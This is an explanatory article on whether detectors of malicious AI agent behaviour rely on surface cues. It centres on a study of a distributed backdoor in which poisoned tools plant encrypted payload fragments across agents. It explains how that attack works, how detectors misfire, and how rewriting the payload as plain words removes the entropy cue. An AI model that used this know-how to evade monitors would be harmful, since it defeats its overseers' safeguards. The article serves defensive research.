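# Do detectors of malicious AI agent behaviour still work when surface cues such as encoding signatures are removed?

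## What a surface cue is and how a detector comes to depend on it

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps. At each step it writes out some reasoning (a thought), calls a tool such as a search engine or a database (an action), and reads the text the tool returns (a tool observation). The ordered log of these steps is the trace of the run. Because agents act on text from outside and some of their actions are hard to undo, developers monitor them with detectors, which are programs that read a prompt, a single observation or a whole trace and decide whether an attack is under way. Many detectors score very well on test data, and researchers have begun to ask how much of that score comes from recognising the attack itself and how much from recognising some conspicuous mark that the attacks in the data happen to carry.

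A harmless trace might begin with a user asking an agent to find a morning train from Lyon to Turin and put it in a calendar. The agent's first thought is that it needs a timetable, its action is a call to a timetable tool, and the observation is a list of four trains with times and prices. The trace is complete once the agent has picked a train, called the calendar tool, received a confirmation and answered the user.

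Now suppose an attacker edits the page the timetable comes from, adding a sentence that orders the agent to send the user's contacts to an outside address. Text written to make a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or developer's is called a prompt injection. An attacker who controls the timetable tool itself does not need to give the model instructions. The tool can return the correct trains followed by a block of encrypted characters, which the agent has no reason to act on. The agent finishes its task normally, the block stays in its memory, and a program outside the agent later decrypts and runs it. This is a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that makes a system behave as an attacker chose when a secret condition is met. The malicious content it delivers is called the payload. In *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Fernandez Arias,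 Mistry and colleagues (2026) built an attack of roughly this form, which spreads the pieces of one payload over several agents.

Anyone who read the log would probably notice both attacks, but for reasons that have little to do with the harm. The injected sentence is likely to contain a stock phrase about ignoring earlier instructions, and the encrypted block looks unlike anything else in a timetable. These are surface cues, which are properties of an attack's form that can change while the harm stays the same. For example, the attacker could reword the injected sentence and the contacts would still be sent out.

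A detector can have good reason to use a cue. A timetable tool has no reason to return encrypted text, for example, so encrypted output from one is suspicious. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) makes a similar point about tags that mark text as coming from an untrusted source, since these tags carry real information about risk. But a detector whose score depends on a cue protects only for as long as attackers keep the cue.

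### Why encrypted text stands out

Shannon entropy measures how evenly a text spreads over the characters it uses. If p(i) is the share of the text that character i makes up, then

H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i),

in bits per character. A text that repeats one character has an entropy of 0. Two characters in equal shares give 1 bit, and four give 2 bits. If the four have shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the sum is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.375 + 0.375 = 1.75 bits, so uneven use lowers the figure.

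If English used its 26 letters equally often, its entropy would be log₂(26) = 4.70 bits per letter. But English uses E far more than Z, and in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, Shannon calculated 4.14 bits from the letter frequencies known in 1951. More recent counts give about 4.2. Shannon also estimated about one bit per letter for a reader who knows the preceding hundred letters, but a feature that only counts characters ignores context, so it should be compared with the 4.2 figure.

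Encryption produces bytes, many of which don't correspond to printable characters, so programmers usually convert them to base64 before putting them into text. *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006) describes the procedure, which splits every three bytes (24 bits) into four groups of six bits and writes each group as one of 64 printable characters. The entropy of base64 text is therefore at most log₂(64) = 6 bits per character. Encrypted data comes close to this limit because good encryption makes all byte values about equally common. Base64 itself adds no entropy, as Josefsson notes, so an ordinary English sentence in base64 would stay well below 6 bits.

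The encoding also adds length. It replaces every three bytes with four characters, so 300 bytes of encrypted payload add 400 characters to the tool observation that carries them. A third easily measured property is the share of characters that belong to the base64 alphabet. This share is 1 for the encrypted block, apart from any padding at its end. For English prose it is at most about 0.82, because spaces make up about 18% of characters and are not in the alphabet.

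In real traces, the contrast is less clear than 6 bits against 4.2. Tool observations contain digits, capitals, brackets and punctuation, which raise their entropy. A short encoded block cannot reach 6 bits, because a string of 32 characters contains at most 32 different ones and so has an entropy of at most 5 bits. A classifier can still learn to rely on the contrast if it holds often enough in the training data.

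### Why training favours the cue

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes the general problem. It defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but dropped to guessing when the stars and moons appeared elsewhere, because it had learned their location. At least three rules fit the training pictures: shape, location and the number of white pixels (moons are smaller). A test set from the same source can't be used to distinguish them, because they all work there too. The paper also describes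 a classifier for pneumonia in X-rays that had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and did badly on scans from new hospitals.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, carried the idea over to defences against prompt injection and stated a condition under which a shortcut is to be expected:

I(φ(x); z) ≫ I(intent(x); z).

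Here x is a prompt, z is its label (benign or attack), and φ(x) is a surface feature, such as the presence of a certain word. The mutual information I(φ; z) = H(z) − H(z | φ) is the number of bits by which knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about the label. When the condition holds, training can reduce the error using φ alone, and the resulting model may reject any prompt with that feature, even a harmless one.

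As an invented example, suppose half of the training data are attacks, and the cue occurs in 95% of attacks and in no harmless case. The label then has an entropy of 1 bit, and knowing whether the cue is present removes 0.86 of that bit. Suppose the classifier can also roughly judge intent from the wording, and is correct for 80% of attacks and 80% of harmless cases, whether or not the cue is present. That judgement alone removes 0.28 bits. A classifier that uses only the cue gets 2.5% of the data wrong, compared with 20% for one that uses only intent.

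One might expect a good classifier to combine them, and to fall back on its judgement of intent wherever the cue is missing. In this example that would be a mistake. Of every 1,000 cases, 25 are attacks without the cue and 500 are harmless. The judgement would pick out 20 of the 25, but also 100 of the 500, and the number of errors would go up from 25 to 105. The rule with the fewest errors ignores intent altogether. (A classifier that outputs a probability would still score those 120 cases a little above the rest, since one in six of them is an attack. It would not flag them.)

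Taken literally, though, Li and colleagues' condition cannot hold where the labels are correct, because intent then determines the label and no cue can carry more information about it. The condition makes sense if "intent" means the intent that the classifier can detect. In that case, how easily a network can extract a feature matters as well as how well the feature predicts the label.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separately varied how well a feature predicts the label and how easy it is to extract. Their artificial data had a core feature that agreed with the label 90% of the time and a less predictive shortcut feature that they made easier to extract by scaling it up. When the shortcut agreed with the label 85% of the time and had 64 times the core feature's amplitude, neural networks relied on it more than a statistically optimal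 classifier would. Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, and deeper networks showed more of it. A model can therefore rely too heavily on a cue even when another feature predicts the label better. Length and character mix are among the easiest features to extract from a text, so they are likely cues of this kind, although the experiments used synthetic vectors and images, not agent traces.

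The effect on a detector's score is simple to calculate. Suppose that 95% of attacks carry the cue, and that a detector flags 99% of the attacks with it and 3% of the attacks without it. Its detection rate, the share of all attacks that it flags, is

0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.942.

The detection rate falls to 49% if half of the attacks that carry the cue lose it, and to 3% if all of them do. A second detector that detected the harm itself, and flagged 94.2% of attacks with or without the cue, would have the same score on the original data.

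### Four ways to test for dependence

To test directly whether a detector relies on a cue, researchers have to change the cue and see whether the detector's decision changes. Showing that the cue is present is not enough. Demirkiran and Ernstberger point out that a cue may predict a dataset's labels even if the detector doesn't use it, and that a detector's decisions may correlate with the cue because both correlate with real danger.

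Cue removal means rewriting an attack so that the cue is gone but the attack remains. If the detection rate falls, the detector depended on something that the rewriting changed. Attributing the fall to the cue also requires reason to think that the rewritten version is still an attack and that the rewriting introduced nothing odd of its own. To control for such oddities, Demirkiran and Ernstberger use a placebo edit that changes only white space, and subtract its effect. They also repeat every call, because some detectors are language models and can give different answers to the same input. If the rate does not fall, the detector did not need that cue, though it may depend on another.

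Feature withholding leaves the attack unchanged but removes the feature that measures the cue from the detector's input. It suits classifiers that work from a list of measurements. An experimenter might remove observation length, train the classifier on the remaining features, and measure its performance. The result shows how well the classifier can do with those features, but not that it has lost the cue, because, as *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes, the same information may be present in another feature. For example, a count of distinct words tends to rise with length, so it still carries information about length after the length feature is removed.

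Cue insertion instead adds the cue to harmless input and counts false alarms. Li and colleagues test each harmless prompt in three forms: unchanged, with an added word that is common in attacks (such as "override"), and with an added random technical term of similar length and the same part of speech. If refusals rise only for the attack word, neither the extra length nor the interruption can explain the increase. The test can prove that the cue is enough to set off an alarm, but not that the detector misses attacks without the cue, since the detector might also respond to the harm itself.

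Held-out transfer tests a detector on a language model, task domain or dataset that was absent from its training data. For example, *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) trains on all datasets but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. It does this because some of the datasets contain only attacks and others only harmless prompts, so any feature that identifies the dataset also reveals the label. Researchers don't have to guess the cue beforehand, but this also means that a drop in the score doesn't show which cue the detector relied on. The score may also drop simply because the unseen dataset is harder.

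### Frozen and retrained detectors

Researchers who rewrite the attacks must also decide whether to test the existing detector unchanged (frozen) or retrain it on the changed data first (retrained). Testing a frozen detector shows how a detector already in use would perform if attackers changed the form of their attacks. Retraining tests whether the changed attacks still contain anything a detector of this kind could learn to recognise them by.

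In the example above, the frozen detector catches 3% of attacks without the cue. If the same classifier were retrained on such attacks, it would have to rely on its rough estimate of intent, and would catch 80% of them while flagging 20% of harmless cases. The 80% is not evidence that the deployed detector withstands the change, because that detector has not been retrained. Nor does a high score after retraining show that the detector recognises harm, since it may now depend on a different surface cue.

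*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* found that removing parts of a model's input reduced accuracy far more without retraining than with it. Without retraining, one cannot tell whether accuracy fell because the model needed the missing information or because the altered inputs were unlike its training data. A frozen detector's drop in accuracy may therefore not show that it depended on the removed cue. This distinction hardly matters to a security team during an attack, but it matters when explaining why the detector failed. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) makes a similar distinction in statistics, between how much a given model relies on a variable and how well the training procedure does when it has to fit a new model without that variable. It adds that models of nearly equal accuracy can differ widely in how much they rely on a variable,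 so a finding about one frozen detector may not hold for another with the same score.

### Scores, thresholds and the measures built on them

Most detectors output a score and raise an alarm when it reaches a threshold. Recall is another name for the detection rate. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags. Precision is the share of alarms that are attacks. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). In terms of case counts, it equals 2 × flagged attacks / (2 × flagged attacks + false alarms + missed attacks).

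On a test set of 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless cases, the cue-reading detector would flag 942 attacks and, at a 3% false positive rate, 30 harmless cases. Its precision would be 0.969 and its F1 would be 0.955. Without the cue, it would flag 30 attacks and 30 harmless cases, and its F1 would fall to 0.057.

Precision and F1 depend on how common attacks are. If only one case in a hundred were an attack, the original detector would have a precision of 0.24, assuming the same recall and false-alarm rate. When attacks are common, a detector can have a high F1 even if it can't distinguish safe steps from unsafe ones. In one set of 731 agent steps that Demirkiran and Ernstberger examined, 525 were labelled "unsafe", so a rule that calls every step unsafe scores an F1 of 0.836.

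AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For example, four attacks might score 0.42, 0.38, 0.31 and 0.22, and five harmless cases 0.27, 0.15, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.05. The attack scores higher in 19 of the 20 possible pairs, all but 0.22 against 0.27, so the AUROC is 0.95. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but the threshold determines which cases the detector flags.

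| Threshold | Attacks flagged (of 4) | Harmless cases flagged (of 5) | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.89 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the usual default, the detector catches nothing, even though it ranks malicious behaviour above benign behaviour almost perfectly. This can happen whenever a detector is used on data where all its scores are lower than they were on its training data. For example, Fernandez Arias and colleagues trained a detector on one set of tools and tested it on another, and it had an AUROC of 0.864 but an F1 of 0.000.

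A high AUROC can also mislead. If 100 of 1,000 harmless cases score above every attack and the other 900 score below every attack, the AUROC is 0.90, yet the detector catches no attacks at any false-alarm rate below 10%. Moving the threshold can't fix this, because those 100 harmless cases outrank every attack. A detector that ranks cases well but has a misplaced threshold is easier to fix. The operator can run it on harmless traces from the new setting and set the threshold so that, say, 1% of them trigger an alarm, which requires no examples of attacks.

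## Encrypted fragments in a multi-agent system: what the detectors were reading

*Collaborative Shadows* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced an attack on systems in which several agents share a task. A manager agent splits the user's request into parts, gives each part to a specialised sub-agent and combines their answers. The attacker controls some of the sub-agents' tools. As in the earlier timetable example, a poisoned tool does its normal job but appends encrypted text, which the agents ignore. Here each poisoned tool adds only a fragment of the payload. The fragments collect in the agents' memories, and after the run ends, a component outside the agents assembles and executes the payload.

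On the two main benchmarks in that paper, the attack succeeded in 95% to 100% of runs with each of five language models, and the agents did their ordinary tasks about as well as before. On a harder benchmark, success fell to between 51% and 77%. Zhu and colleagues explain that the models struggled with the tasks themselves and so did not reliably make the tool calls the attack depends on. They left defences to later work.

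Fernandez Arias and colleagues studied how to defend against the attack. It looks well suited to evading checks that judge one step at a time, because no single step contains the whole payload. They rebuilt the attack in their own code, followed runs step by step, and asked how early a detector could raise an alarm. They also asked how much of the warning came from the appearance of the encrypted text, which an attacker could change. The defender in their setup can read every thought, action and observation as it appears, and can stop a run before the outside component receives the agents' memories.

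### The runs and their labels

The rebuilt system works in two tool environments. In the database environment, three sub-agents look up employees, projects and salaries with tools that return tables. In the API environment, the sub-agents call weather, news and geography services, which return structured records with many numbers and coordinates. In both, the attack spreads four fragments over four tool calls, and the payload works only if all four arrive.

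Five open-weight language models served as the agents: Gemma 4 26B, Qwen3.5 35B, Qwen3 4B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.2 3B. Each worked through about a hundred tasks per environment with normal tools and the same tasks with poisoned ones. This produced 2,082 traces averaging 14 steps. The agents received the same instructions in both conditions, and the field names in the logs don't reveal the condition, so a detector can't use either to tell the conditions apart.

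The attack succeeded in 43.6% of the runs that contained fragments. The rate ranged from 14.5% for the least susceptible model to 72.1% for the most susceptible, and the larger models were much easier to attack. The effect of the environment varied by model. The attack succeeded more often in the database environment against two models (80.0% compared with 62.7%, and 70.0% with 54.0%) and more often in the API environment against the other three (84.0% compared with 19.0%, 35.0% with 5.0%, and 22.0% with 7.0%). The explanation that Zhu and colleagues gave for their harder benchmark probably applies here too. An agent that skips one of the four tool calls never collects that fragment, so the attack works better on more capable agents.

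Fernandez Arias and colleagues label a run unsafe only if the outside component assembled the payload and executed it.

| Type of run | Number | Label |
|---|---|---|
| No fragments | 1,101 | safe |
| Fragments, but the payload failed to assemble or run | 553 | safe |
| Fragments, and the payload ran | 428 | unsafe |

This choice has an odd effect on the scores. Consider a detector that flags every trace with an encrypted fragment in it, and no others. It would catch all 428 successful attacks, but it would also flag the 553 failed ones, which count as false alarms. Its precision would be 428/981 = 0.436, and its F1 would be

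2 × 428 / (2 × 428 + 553) = 0.61.

Its accuracy would be 73.4%, below the 79.4% from calling every run safe. These figures are not in the paper, but they follow from its counts. An F1 near 0.61 is therefore no evidence that a detector has trouble noticing encrypted text. To score well above 0.61, a detector needs some way to tell successful attacks from failed ones. The trace doesn't record that difference directly, because assembly happens after the last step. A detector can only infer it, for instance from how many of the four fragments arrived.

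Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), in *AgentDrift*, faced the same problem in a dataset of 12,536 synthetic traces, many containing prompt injections. They also count failed attacks as negatives when they score detection, but they label them separately. They recommend reporting the false-alarm rate for each kind of negative, because detectors go wrong on them for different reasons. A simple classifier they trained flagged failed attacks at nearly twice the rate of ordinary benign runs. In their data, an attack fails because the agent refuses to follow it. In the runs of Fernandez Arias and colleagues, the agents refused nothing, and the tools were as compromised as in the successful attacks. An operator would surely want to know about those runs, so an alarm on one of them is a false alarm only because of how the runs are scored.

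### Detectors with no training on this attack

The first detectors in the study were two small general-purpose language models, which Fernandez Arias and colleagues prompted to read each raw trace and label it safe or unsafe. Qwen2.5 7B called almost everything safe and caught 1.2% of the successful attacks. Llama 3.2 3B flagged most runs and caught 56.3%, but with a precision of only 0.186. Since 20.6% of runs are unsafe, flagging runs at random would give a precision of about 0.206, so both models did worse than random flagging.

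They also tested AgentDoG, a guard model (a language model fine-tuned to judge whether an AI system is behaving safely). The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory trained it on synthetic traces that cover eight sources of risk, including malicious tools and corrupted tool output (*AgentDoG*, 2026). The version with 4 billion parameters was 92.8% accurate on ATBench, a set of 500 traces with tools that did not occur in the training data, and 91.8% accurate on R-Judge, a benchmark from another group.

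On the distributed backdoor, AgentDoG's accuracy was 25.9%. It flagged 91.8% of all runs, including 93.2% of the unsafe runs and about 91% of the safe ones. Its F1 of 0.341 is the same as that of a rule that calls every run unsafe.

Fernandez Arias and colleagues attribute all three failures to the agents behaving normally at every step, which leaves a detector of bad behaviour with nothing to find. The definitions partly support this. *AgentDoG* defines a trace as unsafe if any step in it shows unsafe behaviour, and as safe if the agent ignores an injected instruction. Under this definition, an agent that ignores a block of encrypted text and finishes its task has arguably done nothing unsafe, whatever the outside component does later. A guard model that applied the definition perfectly might therefore label every run safe and score an F1 of zero.

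But that explanation predicts few alarms, and AgentDoG raised about 1,910. Only 981 runs contained fragments, so at least 930 of the alarms were on runs with no attack, and something else must have triggered them. Possible triggers include the multi-agent log format and the mistakes that small models make during ordinary tasks. The result shows that AgentDoG is useless on these traces as it stands, but it doesn't rule out that a guard model could learn to recognise the attack. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) describes a successor with an added stage of reinforcement learning, and that model could well behave differently on such traces.

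### Length and its substitutes

The remaining detectors learned from the runs themselves. Two of them, Random Forest and Gradient Boosting, use decision trees, which sort cases by thresholds on measured features. A random forest averages many independently grown trees, while gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Fernandez Arias and colleagues first trained both on ten features that take little computation, including the average length of the observations and of the agents' thoughts.

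Both classifiers beat every general-purpose detector. In Gradient Boosting, observation length accounted for about 60% of the feature importance (a measure of how much each feature contributes to the trees' decisions), and thought length for most of the rest. When the researchers removed both lengths and retrained the Random Forest on the other eight features, its F1 fell from 0.686 to 0.116.

| Detector | Recall | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
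|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, prompted | 0.012 | 0.056 | 0.019 | 75.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, prompted | 0.563 | 0.186 | 0.280 | 40.3% |
| AgentDoG | 0.932 | 0.209 | 0.341 | 25.9% |
| Random Forest, 10 features | 0.642 | 0.740 | 0.686 | 87.9% |
| Gradient Boosting, 10 features | 0.701 | 0.732 | 0.714 | 88.5% |
| Random Forest, 8 features (no length) | 0.072 | 0.324 | 0.116 | 78.1% |
| *Calling every run safe* | 0 | – | 0 | 79.4% |
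| *Flagging every encrypted fragment (calculated)* | 1 | 0.436 | 0.61 | 73.4% |

The paper concludes that these classifiers were measuring the size of the payload. This is convincing for observation length, because each fragment lengthens the observation that carries it. Thought length is harder to explain this way, because the agents ignore the fragments. It may instead have indicated which language model the agents were using. Some models write more than others, and the attack succeeded about five times as often against the most susceptible model as against the least. A classifier that could recognise the model would therefore predict the outcome better, even if it learned nothing more about the payload.

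The attack leaves traces other than length, despite the fall to 0.116. With a second set of 22 features that excluded length, Gradient Boosting reached an F1 of 0.886, compared with 0.714 for the smaller set that included it. The two main features in the second set are the Shannon entropy of the observations and their share of base64 characters. With the same set, Gradient Boosting scored a similar 0.891 on 300 additional traces from tasks that were not in the training data.

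Withholding length ruined the Random Forest, apparently because its eight remaining features included no good substitute. Another classifier did very well without length because its larger feature set included two substitutes, entropy and the share of base64 characters. Encryption raises both of these as well as lengthening the observation. The size of the drop after withholding a feature therefore depends on the whole feature set, not just on the feature withheld.

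Statisticians call this kind of feature withholding leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO. Little, Zheng and Allen (2025), in *iLOCO*, point out that it can make two important features both appear unimportant if they are correlated. Their remedy is to remove both features as well. If Δ(j) and Δ(k) are the rises in error when the model loses feature j or feature k, and Δ(j,k) is the rise when it loses both, then

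iLOCO = Δ(j) + Δ(k) − Δ(j,k).

In an invented example, a detector gets 5% of cases wrong when it has both length and entropy, 6% when it lacks only one of them, and 20% when it lacks both. Removing either feature alone raises the error rate by 1 percentage point and removing both raises it by 15, so iLOCO is 1 + 1 − 15 = −13. A strongly negative value like this shows that the two features matter but can replace each other. A positive value would show that they are useful mainly in combination.

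The two feature sets of Fernandez Arias and colleagues don't allow this calculation, because they differ in many features besides length and entropy. A separate comparison in the same paper comes closer. They ran one type of detector on the encrypted data with and without observation length, kept entropy available in both versions, and allowed each version false alarms on about 1% of the runs without fragments. The detector caught 99.3% of successful attacks with length and 99.5% without it, so it didn't need length when it could still measure entropy.

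Access to the right measurements was not enough on its own, however. The study also included three anomaly detectors (Isolation Forest, One-Class SVM and Local Outlier Factor), which learn what clean runs look like and flag whatever differs. None of the three reached an AUROC of 0.7, although encrypted text never occurs in clean runs, and even when the training and test runs came from the same mix of environments. The paper gives two reasons. Averaging features over a whole run dilutes a signal that appears in only one or two steps, and a detector trained without examples of attacks has no basis for separating the differences that matter from those that don't. The second reason is probably more important, because Gradient Boosting also used features computed over whole runs. An anomaly detector may score an unusually long news item as high as an encrypted block.

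### How Gradient Boosting separates successful attacks from failed ones

Gradient Boosting's F1 of 0.886 is far above the 0.61 that a detector would get by flagging all encrypted text. An F1 of 0.886 allows at most about 110 false alarms, and Gradient Boosting could have had that many only if it caught all 428 successful attacks. It therefore classified at least 440 of the 553 failed attacks as safe, even though they also contained encrypted text.

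Recognising the language model and the environment would help, but not enough. Going by the success rates in the paper, a rule that flagged encrypted text only in the five combinations of model and environment where more than half of the attacks succeeded would have an F1 of about 0.75.

The amount of encrypted text is a more likely explanation. The payload needs all four fragments, so a run that collects only one or two fails. Each further fragment raises the average entropy and the average share of base64 characters, and a classifier trained on outcomes can learn roughly how high these averages must be for an attack to succeed. It would then be a crude counter of fragments. Counting fragments reflects more about how the attack works than noticing encrypted text does, but it still depends on the fragments looking encrypted. Breaking down the alarms by the number of fragments in each run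 would show whether this explanation is right. The timing of the alarms supports it indirectly.

### Early warning from a single observation

Fernandez Arias and colleagues tested how early Gradient Boosting would raise an alarm. They gave it the first step of a run, then the first two steps, and so on, and recorded when its score first crossed the threshold. They trained one version on complete runs, as in the results above, and another on partial runs of every length, each labelled with the run's eventual outcome.

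| Trained on | Threshold | Successful attacks caught | Median step of first alarm | Median steps left | False alarms, runs without fragments | False alarms, all safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete runs | 0.5 | 99.1% | 8 | 5 | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| Complete runs | 0.75 | 94.9% | 9 | 4 | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| Complete runs | 0.9 | 86.0% | 11 | 3 | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| Unfinished runs | set for 1% false alarms | 99.5% | 1 | 12 | 1.1% | 27.6% |

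The version trained on unfinished runs caught 99.5% of successful attacks, with a median of twelve steps left. Its false-alarm rate over all safe runs was 27.6%, but hardly any of the alarms fell on harmless work, where that rate would be intolerable in practice. The rate on runs without fragments was 1.1%, or about 12 runs, so the other 440 or so false alarms must have come from failed attacks. About 80% of all failed attacks set off this detector.

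At a threshold of 0.5, the version trained on complete runs flagged only 30.7% of the failed attacks, and its first alarm came a median of six steps after the first fragment. A fragment counter would behave similarly, because it could not raise an alarm until enough fragments had arrived. The other version was trained on many examples in which a run had only just received its first fragment but was already labelled "unsafe". That training favoured raising the alarm at the first fragment, even though nothing at that point showed whether the rest would follow.

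Neither version could give a warning before the attack began. Fewer than 1% of their detections came before the first fragment, which is expected because an attacked run is the same as a clean one until that point.

How much the twelve steps matter depends on the attack. In this one, the payload is assembled only after the run ends, so an alarm at any point during the run, even from the slowest detector in the table, leaves time to intervene. The operator must also control the handover of the agents' memories to whatever processes them next. Fernandez Arias and colleagues acknowledge that a payload that could assemble itself unseen during the run would remove this margin.

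They also asked whether a detector needs the earlier steps at all. For comparison, they trained a minimal detector that reads only the current observation. It measures the observation's entropy, its share of base64 characters and its share of characters outside the basic ASCII set, with or without its length. On the encrypted data, again with a budget of 1% false alarms on runs without fragments, it caught 100% of successful attacks with length and 93.7% without. The detector that reads the whole run so far caught 99.3% and 99.5%. All four versions typically raised their first alarm within the first two steps. With length available, then, the rest of the run added nothing, and without it the rest of the run added about six percentage points. (The comparison came out differently once the researchers had rewritten the payload as ordinary words.)

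This is surprising because the study starts from the premise that a check on single steps can't recognise an attack spread over many. No single observation contains the whole payload, and a detector would need all four fragments to reconstruct the program. But although splitting the payload hides what the program does, a detector can still notice that a salary lookup has returned a block of encrypted text. The study makes the same distinction, and calls noticing that someone is planting a payload "a smaller claim" than recovering it.

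The high detection rates are therefore little evidence of how well the detectors recognise that an attack is distributed. A single poisoned tool that returned one encrypted block would presumably set off the same detectors. The authors recommend that anyone who builds a detector for whole runs also test one that reads only the current observation. Without that comparison, it is easy to credit the detector with combining evidence from several agents when one conspicuous observation was enough.

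### From one environment to the other

In all the results so far, the training data included runs from both environments. Fernandez Arias and colleagues also trained detectors in one environment and tested them in the other, without adjusting the threshold. They compared Gradient Boosting, using the 22 features without length, with a Qwen3-4B language model they had fine-tuned to label runs from the raw text of the thoughts, actions and observations.

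| Test | Gradient Boosting F1 | Gradient Boosting AUROC | Qwen3-4B F1 | Qwen3-4B AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same environments and tasks | 0.886 | 0.988 | 0.905 | 0.990 |
| Same environments, new tasks | 0.891 | 0.983 | 0.849 | 0.988 |
| Trained on API, tested on database | 0.000 | 0.864 | 0.531 | 0.886 |
| Trained on database, tested on API | 0.647 | 0.896 | 0.639 | 0.951 |

The small differences in the first row mean little, because the researchers used five-fold cross-validation for Gradient Boosting and a single split for Qwen3-4B. Neither detector had much trouble with new tasks, but a new environment was a serious obstacle.

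The detector mentioned earlier, which ranked runs fairly well but had its threshold in the wrong place, was Gradient Boosting trained on the API runs and tested on the database system. The paper notes that ordinary output differs between the two environments, but not in which direction. One possible explanation for the results is that API output normally has higher entropy than database tables. A threshold learned from API runs would then be too high for database runs and would miss attacks even when fragments were present. A threshold learned from database runs would be too low for the API and would produce false alarms. The same difference could explain why all the anomaly detectors trained on clean API runs ranked attacked database runs as more typical than safe ones (an AUROC below 0.5), since encrypted text might make a table look more like API output.

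Fine-tuning raised the F1 in the harder direction from 0.000 to 0.531. Fernandez Arias and colleagues regard this as a partial recovery, which seems natural next to the 0.905 that the model reached on familiar environments. The labels put it in a different light. In the database environment, 36.3% of the runs with fragments ended in a successful attack. A detector that flagged every encrypted fragment there, and nothing else, would have a precision of 0.363, a recall of 1 and an F1 of

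2 × 0.363 × 1 / (0.363 + 1) = 0.53.

This is almost exactly the fine-tuned model's score. In the API environment, where 51.2% of such runs ended in success, the same calculation gives 0.68, and the two detectors scored 0.647 and 0.639. The fine-tuned model may therefore have spotted encrypted text nearly as well in the new environment as in the old one, and lost only its ability to tell which attacks would succeed. The F1 scores can't prove this, because other combinations of missed attacks and false alarms would give the same values. Separate false-alarm rates for clean runs and failed attacks, of the kind Pinjari and Saint-Germain recommend, would show whether it did.

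The AUROC values are partly consistent with this reading. A detector that responded only to encrypted text would score every successful attack above every clean run and the same as every failed attack. With ties counted as half, its AUROC would be about 0.83 in the database environment and 0.84 in the API environment. Gradient Boosting is not far above these values after the change of environment (0.864 and 0.896), although it had reached 0.988 before. The fine-tuned model's 0.951 on the API runs is clearly higher, so it must have kept some ability to rank successful attacks above failed ones there.

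Fine-tuning recovered a usable threshold but took 4.76 hours in total on a data-centre GPU, whereas Gradient Boosting trains in seconds. Fine-tuning also did not improve F1 in the transfer from database to API. An operator with clean runs from the new environment could first try resetting the Gradient Boosting detector's threshold. With either remedy, detection would still depend on the encrypted text being present.

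## The same runs with the payload rewritten as ordinary words

The encrypted text gave the attack away, but an attacker could encode the same program differently. Fernandez Arias and colleagues therefore built a second version of their corpus that represents each fragment with ordinary English words. The outside component could still decode these words to recover the payload, but the poisoned observations no longer have the entropy or character mix of ciphertext.

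### What the rewriting holds fixed

The researchers edited the logs of the existing attacked runs, replacing the encrypted text at the end of every poisoned observation with the same fragment in ordinary words. They left the thoughts, the actions, the rest of each observation, the timing of the fragments and the label unchanged, then retrained every detector on the edited runs. Because they edited existing logs instead of collecting new runs, a change in a detector's results can be attributed to the form of the payload rather than to chance differences in which tools the agents called and which attacks succeeded.

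All the results below are therefore for retrained detectors. The study never tested a detector trained on ciphertext on payloads written as words. Such a detector would probably do much worse, and an operator would need to know how much worse if an attacker suddenly switched encodings.

The edit also affects only the attacked runs, so the coded words appear only there, and a retrained detector can succeed by learning their style. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested a detector of harmful prompts on paraphrased, translated and encoded text. They applied each change to both harmless and harmful prompts so that the change itself could not reveal the label.

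Rewriting also leaves length as a cue, since observations with reworded fragments are still about a third longer than clean ones. Fernandez Arias and colleagues withheld the length features from some detectors, which is a weaker control than matching the runs for length, because other features can still reflect length. Matching can make a large difference. In *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a classifier only on the length of the traces in R-Judge, and it reached an AUROC of 0.940. Its AUROC fell to 0.500 against attacks of the same length as harmless runs.

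### What editing a log cannot show

The agents in these logs read ciphertext, and their later reasoning and actions followed from it. They might have acted differently if they had read strings of English words instead, and the attack works only if they make four particular tool calls. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added one irrelevant document to simulated customer-service tasks. On the retail tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 74.8 to 70.4 and DeepSeek-R1's from 63.9 to 36.1.

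Irrelevant text can also change how often agents call tools. In *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026), adding irrelevant records to the data that agents could look up led DeepSeek-V4-Flash to make 1.65 more information-gathering calls per task on average and GLM-5.2 to make 0.67 more. The increase of 0.33 for Qwen3.8-Flash was within sampling error. In the distributed attack, extra calls could bring in a missing fragment or lengthen the run after the last fragment, and neither effect would appear in an edited log.

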